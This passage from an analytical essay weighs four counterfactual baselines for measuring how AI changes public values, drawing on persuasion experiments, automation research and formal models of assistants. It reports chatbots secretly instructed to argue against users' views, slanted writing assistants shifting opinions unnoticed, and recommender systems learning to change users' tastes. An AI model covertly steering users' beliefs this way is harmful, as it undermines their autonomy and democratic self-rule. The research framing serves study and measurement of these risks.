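A rival system's influence also depends on its reputation. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people had first heard that it was biased against their party. In the experiment with the slanted versions of GPT-3.5, by contrast, the models influenced participants who noticed the slant as much as those who didn't, but nobody had warned participants beforehand. A model with a partisan reputation may therefore influence the other party's supporters less than the same model would under another name.

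### Could a neutral chatbot be the baseline?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no chatbot can be politically neutral. That would rule out an attractive baseline, since any difference from a neutral chatbot would count as bias in the actual system. They argue that the moderate position between left and right is itself political, and that taking no position tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Neutrality is also hard to verify, because we would have to know either the chatbot's consequences in advance or its developers' intentions. The texts that models learn from and the people who rate their answers are also biased.

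A chatbot that mostly declines to take sides can still influence people's opinions. The neutral version of GPT-3.5 refused to take a position on 76 per cent of the questions in a standard political quiz, yet it still moved people's opinions on the liberal topics. A chatbot's default answers may also favour one side. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found that when ChatGPT knew nothing about the user, its answers most resembled those it gave to users with left-leaning opinions.

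Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue that developers should still aim for neutrality, because a system can be more or less neutral. They propose eight ways to approximate it, each with drawbacks. A chatbot might refuse to answer, which is clear but unhelpful, or present every reasonable view, which is informative but can make weak claims look as good as strong ones. It might give all users the same answer, or openly match each user's leanings. For society as a whole, they suggest models that differ widely from one another.

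Each of these would make a different baseline. For example, the actual chatbot might recommend a carbon tax. An alternative that refuses to discuss taxes would leave users with the opinions they get elsewhere, while one that presents every reasonable view might introduce them to arguments they had never heard. A researcher can use either as the baseline, but the result measures the difference between two ways of handling the question, not bias, even if the researcher calls the alternative neutral.

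### What changing the design would not remove

The third baseline counts as AI-caused only what is peculiar to the actual systems. An effect that the alternatives would have had as well disappears from the result, even if it is large. Let A be the actual level of some value, B its level with the alternative system and N its level with no AI. Then

A − N = (A − B) + (B − N)

The first bracket is the effect this baseline measures, and the second is what it leaves out.

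Suppose 60 per cent of adults in a country without AI would think it important to form their own opinion before asking for advice. With the assistants people actually use, the figure is 45 per cent, because asking first is so easy.

| Alternative system | Support with the alternative | Effect of the actual design | Effect the comparison leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's assistant | 46% | −1 point | −14 points |
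| An assistant that asks for the user's view before giving its own | 56% | −11 points | −4 points |

The total is −15 points in both rows. A comparison with the rival misses nearly all of it, because both assistants encourage the same dependence. The second alternative shows that most of this dependence comes from a choice both companies happened to make, not from AI itself. The comparison can therefore miss effects that a different AI would not have.

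The same caution applies to tendencies found in many models. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) found that models from several families were more likely to accept arguments from left-leaning users than from right-leaning ones. Comparing one of these models with another would hide that tendency, but it is not built into AI, because changing the political material used to adapt the models could alter it substantially. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports that six chatbots supported an existing policy about 70 per cent of the time, but only about 34 per cent when the same trade-off appeared as a new proposal. If chatbots like these made the public more attached to existing policies, a comparison among the six could miss the change.

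This baseline could also hide an increase in uniformity. If everyone asks the same assistant what makes a good marriage, their ideas may become more alike. A rival assistant might favour different ideas but make people just as similar, so comparing the two would show a difference in average opinion but not the loss of variety. A better baseline for studying uniformity would be a society whose members use many dissimilar assistants. It is uncertain whether chatbots do make people more alike. In Hewitt and colleagues' experiment, conversations about policy slightly widened the spread of opinions, though not significantly more than conversations about travel did. The experiment tested only a single ten-minute conversation, so it cannot show the effect of using the same assistant for years.

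### Why compare designs at all?

The main argument for this baseline is that developers can act on the result. A company can choose which of two chatbot versions to release, but it cannot remove AI from the world. Stray and colleagues similarly concentrate on the algorithm when discussing recommender systems because platforms and regulators have the most control over it. This baseline is also easier to study than a world without AI, because researchers can compare two designs in a randomised experiment and don't have to guess how alternatives such as libraries and human advisers would have developed.

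But developers can also delay a product, limit who uses it or decide not to build it, and comparing two finished chatbots doesn't show the effects of those options. An industry can also miss an effect that all its products share. If ten companies each compare their assistant with the other nine, and all ten assistants reduce people's willingness to think a problem through alone by the same amount, every company will correctly report that its own design makes no difference. To find that effect by comparing designs, at least one company would have to test an assistant unlike any on the market, such as one that waits for the user to attempt an answer first.

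## Fourth baseline: AI exists but is not used to persuade

In the fourth baseline, people have the same AI systems as we do, from the same date, but nobody uses them to change what other people believe or value. Firms still automate jobs, researchers use AI to look for new drugs, and pupils get help with algebra. But political parties don't use chatbots to win votes, and no company tells its assistant to promote a policy.

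Comparing the actual world with this baseline measures how much of a change in values came through AI persuasion. AI's other effects on values occur in both worlds, so the comparison excludes them.

### Cutting one route

AI can affect public values by several routes. A woman may come to favour a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, because a chatbot argued for it or because software took over her job. In 2001 Judea Pearl defined a path-specific effect as the part of a cause's effect that comes through one chosen route, with the other routes left as they are.

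Let V(p, w) be the share of a public that holds some value. Here p stands for the persuasive uses of AI, and w for everything else that AI changes, such as work, wealth and knowledge. A subscript 1 means "as things actually are" and a 0 means "as they would be without AI". Then

effect through persuasion = V(p₁, w₁) − V(p₀, w₁)

Both terms contain w₁, because people in the baseline live with all the other consequences of AI.

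In a hypothetical country, 46 per cent of adults support a basic income. Support would be 40 per cent if AI had taken the same jobs but nobody had used it to persuade, and 30 per cent if AI had never existed. AI has therefore raised support by 6 points relative to the fourth baseline and by 16 points relative to the first. The 10-point difference comes from changes in people's lives, such as lost jobs, rather than from persuasion.

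### A system that gains nothing by changing opinions

Path-specific effects are also useful in training AI. Like the system that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, a recommender system rewarded for clicks can learn to change its users' tastes instead of serving them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to remove that incentive. It calls a state such as a user's political beliefs "delicate" because it is hard to say which beliefs deserve a reward and easy to do harm by manipulating them.

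Ordinary training scores an action a by the total reward U(a, Z(a)), where Z(a) is the way the user's opinions develop after that action. Farquhar and colleagues replace this with

U(a, Z(ā))

where ā is a default action. The system then gets credit for everything its action achieves except what it achieves by changing opinions. To work out Z(ā), a developer can simulate a trusted policy, assume a rule for how opinions normally develop, or freeze them as they are now.

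In their simplest example, which doesn't involve opinions, a robot has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person standing beside a river blocks the short way. An ordinary robot pushes the person in and takes the short way. The new score is calculated as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the robot goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short way, because it still responds to changes it had no incentive to cause.

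Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a recommender system whose users become more interested in whatever it shows them. Their method slowed the drift in users' tastes without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations. It did not stop the drift, and even articles picked at random changed tastes somewhat, so a system can influence people without having an incentive to do so.

The fourth baseline has two possible versions. The first removes only AI uses that are meant to change beliefs or values, so accidental influence remains in both worlds and doesn't count as an effect of AI. The second counts accidental influence by removing every AI message that changes beliefs or values, whatever its purpose, but this might remove most of what a chatbot writes.

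### A campaign chatbot, a tutor and a search summary

A campaign chatbot counts as persuasive under either version. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* describes an experiment in which American voters talked for about six minutes to a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Trump supporters who got the pro-Harris chatbot moved almost four points towards her, and Harris supporters who got the pro-Trump one moved more than two points towards him. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland.

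A tutor is harder to classify. Suppose a pupil asks how well prisons prevent crime, and after an hour of statistics she no longer believes in long sentences. The tutor was meant to teach her, but a campaign for shorter sentences might have used the same statistics. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that the most persuasive AI systems and people made the most checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the AI to short, slow messages, it made about 12 such claims per conversation instead of 37. It became less persuasive, and people felt they had learned less.

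So the use of facts doesn't distinguish a tutor from a persuader, and neither does the accuracy of those facts, because a campaign can persuade people with true claims alone. In Hackenburg and colleagues' data, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people could hardly tell them apart. The remaining difference is purpose. A tutor should be satisfied if the pupil understands the statistics and still wants long prison sentences.

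It may be unclear whose purpose counts when AI summarises search results. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed mock search results on disputed health topics to 2,004 people. The pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, one that stressed harms, or no summary. Attitudes moved towards the summary's position by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Support for related policies moved significantly only after summaries that stressed harms.

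A search company may offer AI summaries only to save its users time. But if a drinks manufacturer fills the web with flattering articles so that the summaries will repeat them, the manufacturer is using the summaries to persuade. The fourth baseline would then have to remove those articles and keep the summaries.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

Writing assistants make the boundary even less clear, because the person they influence is also the one making the argument. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote unaided, while the others saw text suggested by GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

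People with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for the side it favoured. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of the control group. Haste explains only part of the effect on the posts, since people who spent four to six minutes writing their five sentences showed it too. Few people noticed the slant, and even when the assistant contradicted their own opinion, only 30 per cent said its suggestions were unbalanced.

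Jakesch and colleagues call this "latent persuasion". They chose the model's slant in their experiment, but they point out that a language model can also be slanted towards an opinion by accident. A baseline that removes only deliberate persuasion would keep such a model and its effects on people's opinions.

Later experiments found the same kind of effect on other topics. In one study, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, people wrote about issues such as the death penalty and standardised testing. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people with a biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people without one. Even people who accepted none of its suggestions shifted. According to the study's abstract, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*,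 the same suggestions had less effect when people read them as plain text, and warning people about the bias didn't help. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests that one reason for the shift is that the assistant determined which ideas writers saw, although they accepted only those they agreed with.

All these assistants had instructions to take a side. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, tested one that had no such instructions. They asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a chatbot as they liked. Heavy use was associated with nearly 70 per cent more essays that took neither side. But participants chose how much to use it, so the heavy users may have cared less about the question to begin with. A neutral essay also doesn't prove that its writer has become neutral.

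Ordinary assistants can also make their users more persuasive. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), British adults wrote paragraphs of political opinion, then edited an AI version until it reflected their views. They left the AI text untouched 77 per cent of the time. Readers who didn't know about the AI thought the writers more confident and more extreme when they read the AI versions than when they read the writers' own paragraphs. In a later test, AI-written paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further, on a 100-point scale, than human ones did. The assistants' developers did not set out to promote these opinions, but a person who sends such a paragraph to a newspaper probably does want to persuade. It is hard to say whether the baseline should remove the whole letter, only the assistant's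 changes to it, or neither.

### AI or no message, AI or a human persuader

Even for deliberate persuasion, the size of the effect depends on what replaces it. Hackenburg and colleagues measured several alternatives on the same task. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, held a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and were paid to prepare for about eight hours.

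| Alternative to a conversation with persuasive AI | Extra shift in agreement due to AI |
|---|---|
| A chat with ChatGPT about something non-political | About 13 points |
| A member of the public | 8.2 points |
| A top performer in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 points |
| A professional canvasser | 5.9 points |
| An elite debater | 4.6 points |

The top row compares AI persuasion with no persuasion, and the others compare it with human persuasion. Which row shows how much a campaign's chatbots changed voters' minds depends on what the campaign would have done without them. It is the top row if the campaign would not have tried to persuade voters, and the canvasser row if it would have hired canvassers. Hackenburg and colleagues make the same point about possible benefits, noting that AI persuasion could leave citizens better informed, but only if it is more accurate than the persuasion it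 displaces.

Advertising is another alternative to AI persuasion. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models in experiments with 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

These comparisons are between single messages, but AI also changes how many messages a campaign can afford. Suppose chatbots talk to 1 million of an electorate's 10 million voters and move each by 13 points, which raises average agreement by 1.3 points. If canvassers reached as many voters and moved each by 7 points, they would raise the average by 0.7 points, so a little under half of the chatbots' effect would be due to using AI instead of people. If the campaign could afford only 100,000 visits, canvassers would raise the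 average by 0.07 points, and nearly all of the chatbots' effect would be due to AI. Anyone using a baseline with human persuaders therefore has to specify how many there are.

The effects also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The large shifts measured straight after a conversation are therefore weak evidence that AI can permanently change a public's values.

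### Eight weeks of quiet argument

People in these experiments agree to a conversation about politics, but an ordinary user may never start one. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates receiving a message from then accepting it, and persuasion requires both. Most experiments guarantee that participants receive the message.

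In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested both steps together. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and other features of commercial products. After 3,160 American voters had used it for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided them into three groups for eight weeks. The first group kept the ordinary chatbot. The second got a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against each user's opinion on a universal basic income whenever the topic fitted naturally. The third kept the ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

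The researchers treated one survey question as a vote and estimated that eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 1 percentage point (95 per cent confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). The open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer scale combining three questions, the covert effect was barely statistically significant and only about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

Part of the reason is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people in the covert group never saw it mentioned. The researchers had tried to make it come up more often by choosing a topic linked to everyday worries about money and work and, after five weeks, adding economic news and suggested questions to the home screen. But people who received the arguments more often were no more persuaded. A passing remark in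 a conversation about something else may be much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

The comparison slightly favours the open conversation because the researchers measured its effect within minutes. But timing doesn't explain most of the gap, since the covert effect was still less than a third of the open one among people whose conversations had given the chatbot a chance to persuade them in the last day. A company could instruct its chatbot to argue more forcefully, but users might object. Even with the restrained version tested, people were more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it.

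This experiment comes closer to the fourth baseline than any other described here, since both groups had a capable chatbot and only one group's chatbot was instructed to persuade. It suggests that covert instructions of this kind have so far had little scope to change opinions in everyday use. It doesn't show how much chatbots change opinions without such instructions. If the unmodified chatbot also made people warmer towards basic income, that effect would be present in the control group too, and comparing the groups would not reveal it.

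### Robots and the 2016 election

The routes that this baseline leaves open can matter a great deal. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, studied one of them, work. They started from the idea that people who lose out to technology are more likely to vote for radical change. Comparing local labour markets in the United States, they found significantly more support for Donald Trump in 2016 where industry had been more exposed to robots. They also tested this explanation against others, including offshoring and trade.

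They then estimated what would have happened if exposure to robots had not increased in the years just before the election. Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and with them a majority in the Electoral College. This counterfactual is small and definite because it keeps the robots already at work and removes only the recent increase. But the three states were extremely close, so a modest effect was enough to change the winner. Many industrial robots also contain little that people would now call AI, and a vote can reflect many things besides a change in values.

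Later research supports a link between automation and politics. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) argued that comparing regions can hide what happens to individuals, because automation benefits some people and harms others in the same town. Using data from 13 Western European countries, they found more support for the radical right among the people most exposed to automation. Thewissen and Rueda (2019) found that Europeans in jobs at greater risk of automation were more in favour of redistributing income.

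Living with automation seems to affect people's views more than being told about it. Baobao Zhang (2019) ran three survey experiments that convinced American workers that automation threatened jobs, but their preferences on welfare, immigration and trade did not change. If experience does matter more, AI could change a public's views even if no message about AI, from a machine or a person, had persuaded anyone.

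### Why single out persuasion?

The case for this baseline rests on democratic self-rule, in which people form opinions and use them to direct those in power. If a factory closes and its former workers begin to want higher unemployment benefits, they are judging a new situation for themselves. But if the company behind a popular assistant has it argue for lower taxes on AI companies, the company is helping to shape the opinions that the public will use to direct the company's own regulator.

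Hackenburg and colleagues describe how this could concentrate power. Rich campaigns could buy the most persuasive systems. Even with equal access, the companies that build the systems could decide which positions their models will argue for. The researchers also note that cheap persuasion might help small charities and local activists compete with richer rivals, so the threat depends on who controls the systems as well as how persuasive they are.

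People seem to object to persuasion in particular. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) studies how people in the United States and Britain judge political outreach, and distinguishes a penalty for trying to persuade from a penalty for using AI. Regulators can also act on deliberate persuasion without giving up AI's other uses. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, so outside auditors could look for it by repeatedly asking the chatbot the same questions.

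### What this baseline excuses

Judged against this baseline, AI is not responsible for any value change that comes through work, wealth or knowledge. If half a country's translators lose their jobs to AI and turn against free trade, the baseline contains the same unemployed translators with the same opinions, so the comparison shows no effect. The same is true of a teenager who loses interest in making friends because a companion chatbot is easier company, provided nobody designed the chatbot to have that effect.

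This baseline could suit AI companies well. If covert persuasion moves opinion by about 1 point in ordinary use, a company could truthfully report that its chatbot had hardly changed the public's values through persuasion, even if its products changed them by 20 points in other ways. Companies would also have a reason to describe as much as possible of what their systems do as information or assistance rather than persuasion.

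A defender of this baseline can answer that it is meant to measure only the effect of deliberate persuasion, not AI's total effect. Similarly, a doctor can ask how much smoking damaged a patient's lungs without denying that it also harmed his heart. The answer is fair as long as researchers label the result "change through deliberate persuasion" and don't present it as all the value change that AI causes.

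The self-rule argument may also be wrong to single out persuasion. A town's residents don't choose to have their jobs automated any more than they choose to have a chatbot argue with them. If a few companies can remake people's working lives without asking them, and people's opinions change as a result, the public has lost some control over its values even though nobody tried to persuade it.

### Can the routes be separated?

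The other objection is that persuasion is too closely connected to AI's other effects to be removed on its own. One reason is that the routes can strengthen each other. In the country where 46 per cent support a basic income, suppose that chatbots arguing for it would have raised support only from 30 to 31 per cent if AI had taken no jobs, because the arguments work far better on people who have lost their jobs.

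| | No AI persuasion | AI persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| AI has no other effects | 30% | 31% |
| AI has its actual other effects | 40% | 46% |

Persuasion adds 1 point in the top row and 6 in the bottom row. The extra 5 points appear only when there are both job losses and persuasion. The fourth baseline attributes all 5 to persuasion because it takes the job losses as given, but someone who took the persuasion as given could just as well attribute them to the job losses.

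Changes in opinion also affect the rest of society. If chatbots persuade voters to support a basic income and parliament introduces one, people may leave jobs they dislike and come to care less about careers. If the baseline keeps the new law, its public lives under a policy it never wanted. If the baseline removes the law as well as the persuasion, the comparison also includes changes in values that came from changes in work.

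An online essay about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, takes this worry further. It imagines AI that does what people want while also shaping what they want, and compares it to a self-driving car that steers wherever a weather vane on its own bonnet points. One way out of this loop would be to ask how values would develop in a society that had everything superintelligence makes possible except superintelligence itself, an idea the author calls "ludicrously far-fetched". The fourth baseline requires a smaller change, because it removes only AI's persuasive uses. But if the same system taught people's children, planned their work and answered their questions all day, it is hard to see which of its uses would not affect their opinions.

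Even today's writing assistants show some of this entanglement, since removing their unwanted influence can also remove some of their useful help. Röttger and colleagues tried to stop them from making people's opinions look more extreme. They had a model write several versions of each paragraph and selected the one that best preserved the writer's position. This cut the exaggeration by about 55 per cent, but it also took away some of the clarity and confidence that writers had liked in the AI versions. The share who preferred the AI version to their own fell from 59 to 49 per cent.

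Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single step, experiments cannot identify the path-specific effects they need without further assumptions. In the basic income example, a researcher would need people whose working lives had developed as they do after persuasion but whose opinions had developed as if nobody had persuaded them, and random assignment cannot produce such people. A researcher can set both conditions in a simulation, but the answer then depends on how well the simulation represents society.

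Velez and colleagues changed one instruction and counted all the effects that followed, so they did not have to decide which later effects belonged to persuasion. A baseline for a whole society could similarly be "the same AI, but no company or campaign instructs it to change people's opinions". Researchers can describe that world and, on a small scale, test it. A comparison with this baseline would include persuasion's later effects on laws and jobs, but not the slant of an assistant that nobody told to take sides.

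## The same value changes measured against all four baselines

Each of the four baselines removes something different, so the same change in public values can get different verdicts. In the table below, "AI-caused" means people in the baseline would not have made the change, and "hastened only" means they would have made it later. "Not AI-caused" means they would have changed just as much by the same date. "No answer" means the value has no counterpart in the baseline.

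| Change in values | AI never invented | AI ten years later | Other systems | No persuasive use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes to AI itself | No answer | No answer until AI arrives, then hastened only | Not AI-caused | Not AI-caused |
| More support for redistribution after job losses | AI-caused | Hastened only | Not AI-caused | Not AI-caused |
| An opinion shift from one model's slant | AI-caused | Hastened only | AI-caused | AI-caused if the slant is deliberate, otherwise not |
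| A long-running trend that AI speeds up | Hastened only | Hastened only | Not AI-caused | Not AI-caused |

These verdicts assume that the delayed society reacts to AI as ours did, that the other systems take the same jobs but have a different slant, and that the last baseline removes only deliberate persuasion. Different assumptions can change the verdicts. For example, if the other systems helped workers instead of replacing them, the rise in support for redistribution would count as AI-caused in the third column too.

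Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, count anything that makes a disease occur earlier as a cause of it, much as Bennett did for events in general. By that standard, every "hastened only" entry in the table becomes "AI-caused".

### How firm the verdicts are

Current polls show why attitudes to AI itself are awkward to classify. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports an index of American feeling about AI, based on an October survey of more than 7,300 adults. The index stood at 42 out of 100, which is more negative than positive. As with the poll on the pace of AI, a world without AI would have no equivalent score to subtract from this one.

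People with other AI systems could answer the survey, and the table assumes that they would feel much the same about AI. This assumption is uncertain, but people's feelings about AI don't depend only on how the systems are designed. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans consider the risks of AI very serious, although both parties' supporters live with the same products.

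The row on redistribution describes a reaction that many economists and political scientists would expect, but workers may react in other ways. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Support for redistribution was strongest among people who valued their jobs mainly for the pay. Among people who valued work for its purpose, company or status, the belief that the political system is rigged rose most steeply when they expected AI to harm jobs in their industry. These findings are associations and concern expected rather than actual job losses. Jacobs also points out that the right-wing populist parties whose support has risen with automation often don't favour more generous welfare. A researcher who looked only for support for redistribution could miss much of the effect of job losses.

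The "hastened only" verdict in that row also assumes that people change their minds when jobs disappear. If warnings were enough, a society still waiting for AI might already have changed its values. The evidence on warnings is mixed. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) cites a study by Golin and Rauh in which information about automation increased support for redistribution. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment in which Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 American adults forecasts, ranging from 2026 to 2060, of when AI would transform the economy. Earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about their jobs but did not meaningfully change their support for retraining or a basic income.

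A model's slant is the only change in the table that counts as caused or hastened when measured against all four baselines, and only if somebody intended it. Accidental slants like those Jakesch and colleagues describe don't count against the last baseline, because that baseline already includes them.

Religious decline may be a long-running trend that AI speeds up. The share of Americans with no religion rose from 3 to 10 per cent between 1948 and 2005, then doubled by 2020. Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, compared 68 countries from 2006 to 2019, using surveys of about two million people. The importance of religion fell by about 3 per cent a decade in countries with many industrial robots and hardly changed in countries with few. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for national wealth, phones and electricity.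 They also followed 69,021 New Zealanders for 11 years and linked working with AI to a loss of religious belief.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that people turn to religion partly for help with practical problems, and do so less when machines seem able to solve them. If so, AI affects belief here by changing people's circumstances, and the last baseline would not count the change. The comparison of countries also casts doubt on the verdict "hastened only". If countries with few robots show what would have happened without automation, religion would hardly have declined in those years without it, and automation caused the decline instead of speeding it up. But the American figures from before 2005 suggest some decline was already under way. Countries with few robots also differ from the others in ways the controls may not capture, so the choice between the two verdicts remains open.

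### A model of people and their assistants

We can use a model from Google DeepMind to calculate an example of how much the baselines can disagree, which verdicts in words don't show. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) study what happens when everyone has a personal assistant that learns their values while the world around them changes. They are concerned that such assistants could keep people attached to values that no longer suit their circumstances.

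Imagine a scale that shows how willing people are to change careers. As jobs change faster, it pays to be more willing, and people gradually adapt. But an assistant that has learned that its user likes to stay put may keep recommending the same kind of work, and so hold the user back. The model has three quantities:

- V, the user's values
- E, the values that would suit current conditions best
- M, the assistant's picture of the user's values

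Values follow conditions at rate w, and the assistant pulls them towards its picture with strength a. The picture follows the user's values at rate r:

rate of change of V = w(E − V) + a(M − V)

rate of change of M = r(V − M)

Suppose conditions move at a steady speed s. After a while, values and the assistant's picture also move at speed s, each a fixed distance behind conditions. We can work out that distance in three steps.

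1. The picture moves at speed s, so r(V − M) = s. It therefore trails the user's values by s/r.
2. Values also move at speed s. Putting the first result into the equation for V gives s = w(E − V) − a × s/r.
3. Rearranging gives the distance by which values trail conditions:

E − V = s(1 + a/r) / w

Tomašev and colleagues reach the same result, writing α for a and λ for r. They give the distance as (α + λ)/(λw) times the speed, and dividing the top and bottom of that fraction by λ produces the formula above. They also prove that a public's average values follow the same equations if everyone faces the same conditions, so the formula can describe a society as well as one user.

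### One history, four results

Let w = 0.1, a = 0.2 and r = 0.1. The model's time steps have no fixed length, and here each is a month. The example also assumes that AI, through its effects on work, wealth and knowledge, doubles the speed at which conditions change, from 0.001 to 0.002 a month. Tomašev and colleagues do not make this assumption.

After 300 months with AI, conditions have moved from 0 to 0.60, and the user's values are 0.06 behind, at 0.54. Conditions pull values forward by 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.006 a month. The assistant's picture is 0.02 behind the user's values, so it pulls them back by 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004 a month. Values therefore move forward by 0.002 a month, the same speed as conditions.

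| Baseline | How it differs | Conditions at month 300 | Distance behind | Values | AI-caused change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI never invented | s = 0.001 and no assistants | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.29 | +0.25 |
| AI 120 months later | No AI until month 120 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.42 | +0.12 |
| Other systems | Assistants learn faster, r = 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| No influence from assistants | a = 0 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.58 | −0.04 |

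In this example, AI has moved the public's values forward by 0.25 or back by 0.04, depending on the baseline. The direction varies because AI makes conditions change faster, which draws people's values forward, but its assistants also remind people of their old preferences, which holds their values back.

The world without AI has neither the faster change in conditions nor the assistants' pull on people. Over twenty-five years, the faster change outweighs the pull, so comparing our society with that world gives a large positive result. The delayed society has both effects from month 120. By month 300 its values trail its conditions by the same distance as ours do, so the whole difference between its values and ours comes from the 120 months in which its conditions moved more slowly (120 × 0.001 = 0.12). The last two worlds have the faster change throughout, as ours does, so comparisons with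 them measure only the difference in how strongly the assistants hold people back.

The world without AI reaches 0.54 in month 550, the delayed world in month 360, people with faster-learning assistants in month 285, and people whose assistants have no influence in month 280. AI as a whole has therefore brought this change forward by almost 21 years, while the assistants' influence alone has delayed it by 20 months.

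Setting a to zero removes all of the assistants' influence, including influence that nobody in the story intended. If the fourth baseline removes only deliberate persuasion, a stays at 0.2 and the AI-caused change is zero. The third result also depends on the choice of alternative. If the alternative assistants learned more slowly than the actual ones, with r = 0.05, values would end at about 0.50, and the actual assistants would have moved them forward by 0.04.

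### How much depends on the doubling

The positive results come entirely from the assumption that AI speeds up change. If conditions moved at 0.001 a month in every world, actual values would be at 0.27. The comparison with a world without AI would then give −0.02, and the comparison with the delayed world zero. But if AI increased the speed by about 7 per cent, far less than double, the comparison with a world without AI would turn positive by month 300.

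AI could also slow the change in conditions. In an extension of the model, institutions gradually adapt to what the public values. Assistants that slow changes in people's values therefore slow institutions too, so conditions change more slowly for everyone. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation". If this effect outweighed the push from new technology, even the comparison with a world without AI would give a negative result.

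Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications in their model. Everyone has an assistant, responds to it in the same way and changes smoothly, whereas real people sometimes react against advice and become more extreme. Nobody is born or dies, so 300 months is a long time to apply the model to. The figures show how one history can give opposite results depending on the baseline, and do not forecast what AI will do to anyone's values.

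### Why causal shares need not sum to 100 per cent

The results from different baselines may not add up to a total, because causes can overlap. Suppose support for a tax on robots rises from 40 to 50 per cent, and the rise depends on both job losses and persuasion. A chatbot's argument for the tax convinces only people who have lost their jobs, and they wouldn't have thought of the tax without it.

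If nobody had used AI to persuade, support would have stayed at 40 per cent, so persuasion accounts for all 10 points of the rise. If AI had taken no jobs, support would also have stayed at 40 per cent, so job losses account for all 10 points as well. Together, the two shares add up to 200 per cent of the rise.

The shares can also sum to less than 100 per cent. If either job losses or persuasion alone would have produced the whole rise, removing only one of them would change nothing. Each would then have a share of zero, even though removing both would prevent the rise.

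Epidemiologists have long known that the cases attributed to separate causes can add up to more than the total. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, imagine 1,000 people who smoke and work with asbestos, 35 of whom get lung cancer. One would have got it anyway, 9 get it because of smoking alone, 4 because of asbestos alone, and 21 only because of the two together. Without smoking there would be 30 fewer cases, and without asbestos 25 fewer. These reductions add up to 55, more than the 35 cases that occurred, because both include the same 21 cases.

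The same thing happens with real data. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* discusses a worldwide study that attributed deaths from oesophageal cancer to five risk factors, including smoking, alcohol and a diet low in fruit. The shares added up to 115.8 per cent. When the overlaps were counted separately, about a quarter of the deaths were still due to other factors.

So nobody can find AI's share of a value change by subtracting the shares of other causes from 100 per cent. Rothman and Greenland describe scientists who made this mistake in the 1970s. A paper from the US National Institutes of Health had proposed that work caused as much as 40 per cent of cancers, and the scientists objected that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes left much less than 40 per cent. The objection fails because one case of cancer can have several causes. An AI company would make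 the same mistake if it argued that, because falling wages explain 70 per cent of a change in public opinion, its products can explain at most 30 per cent.

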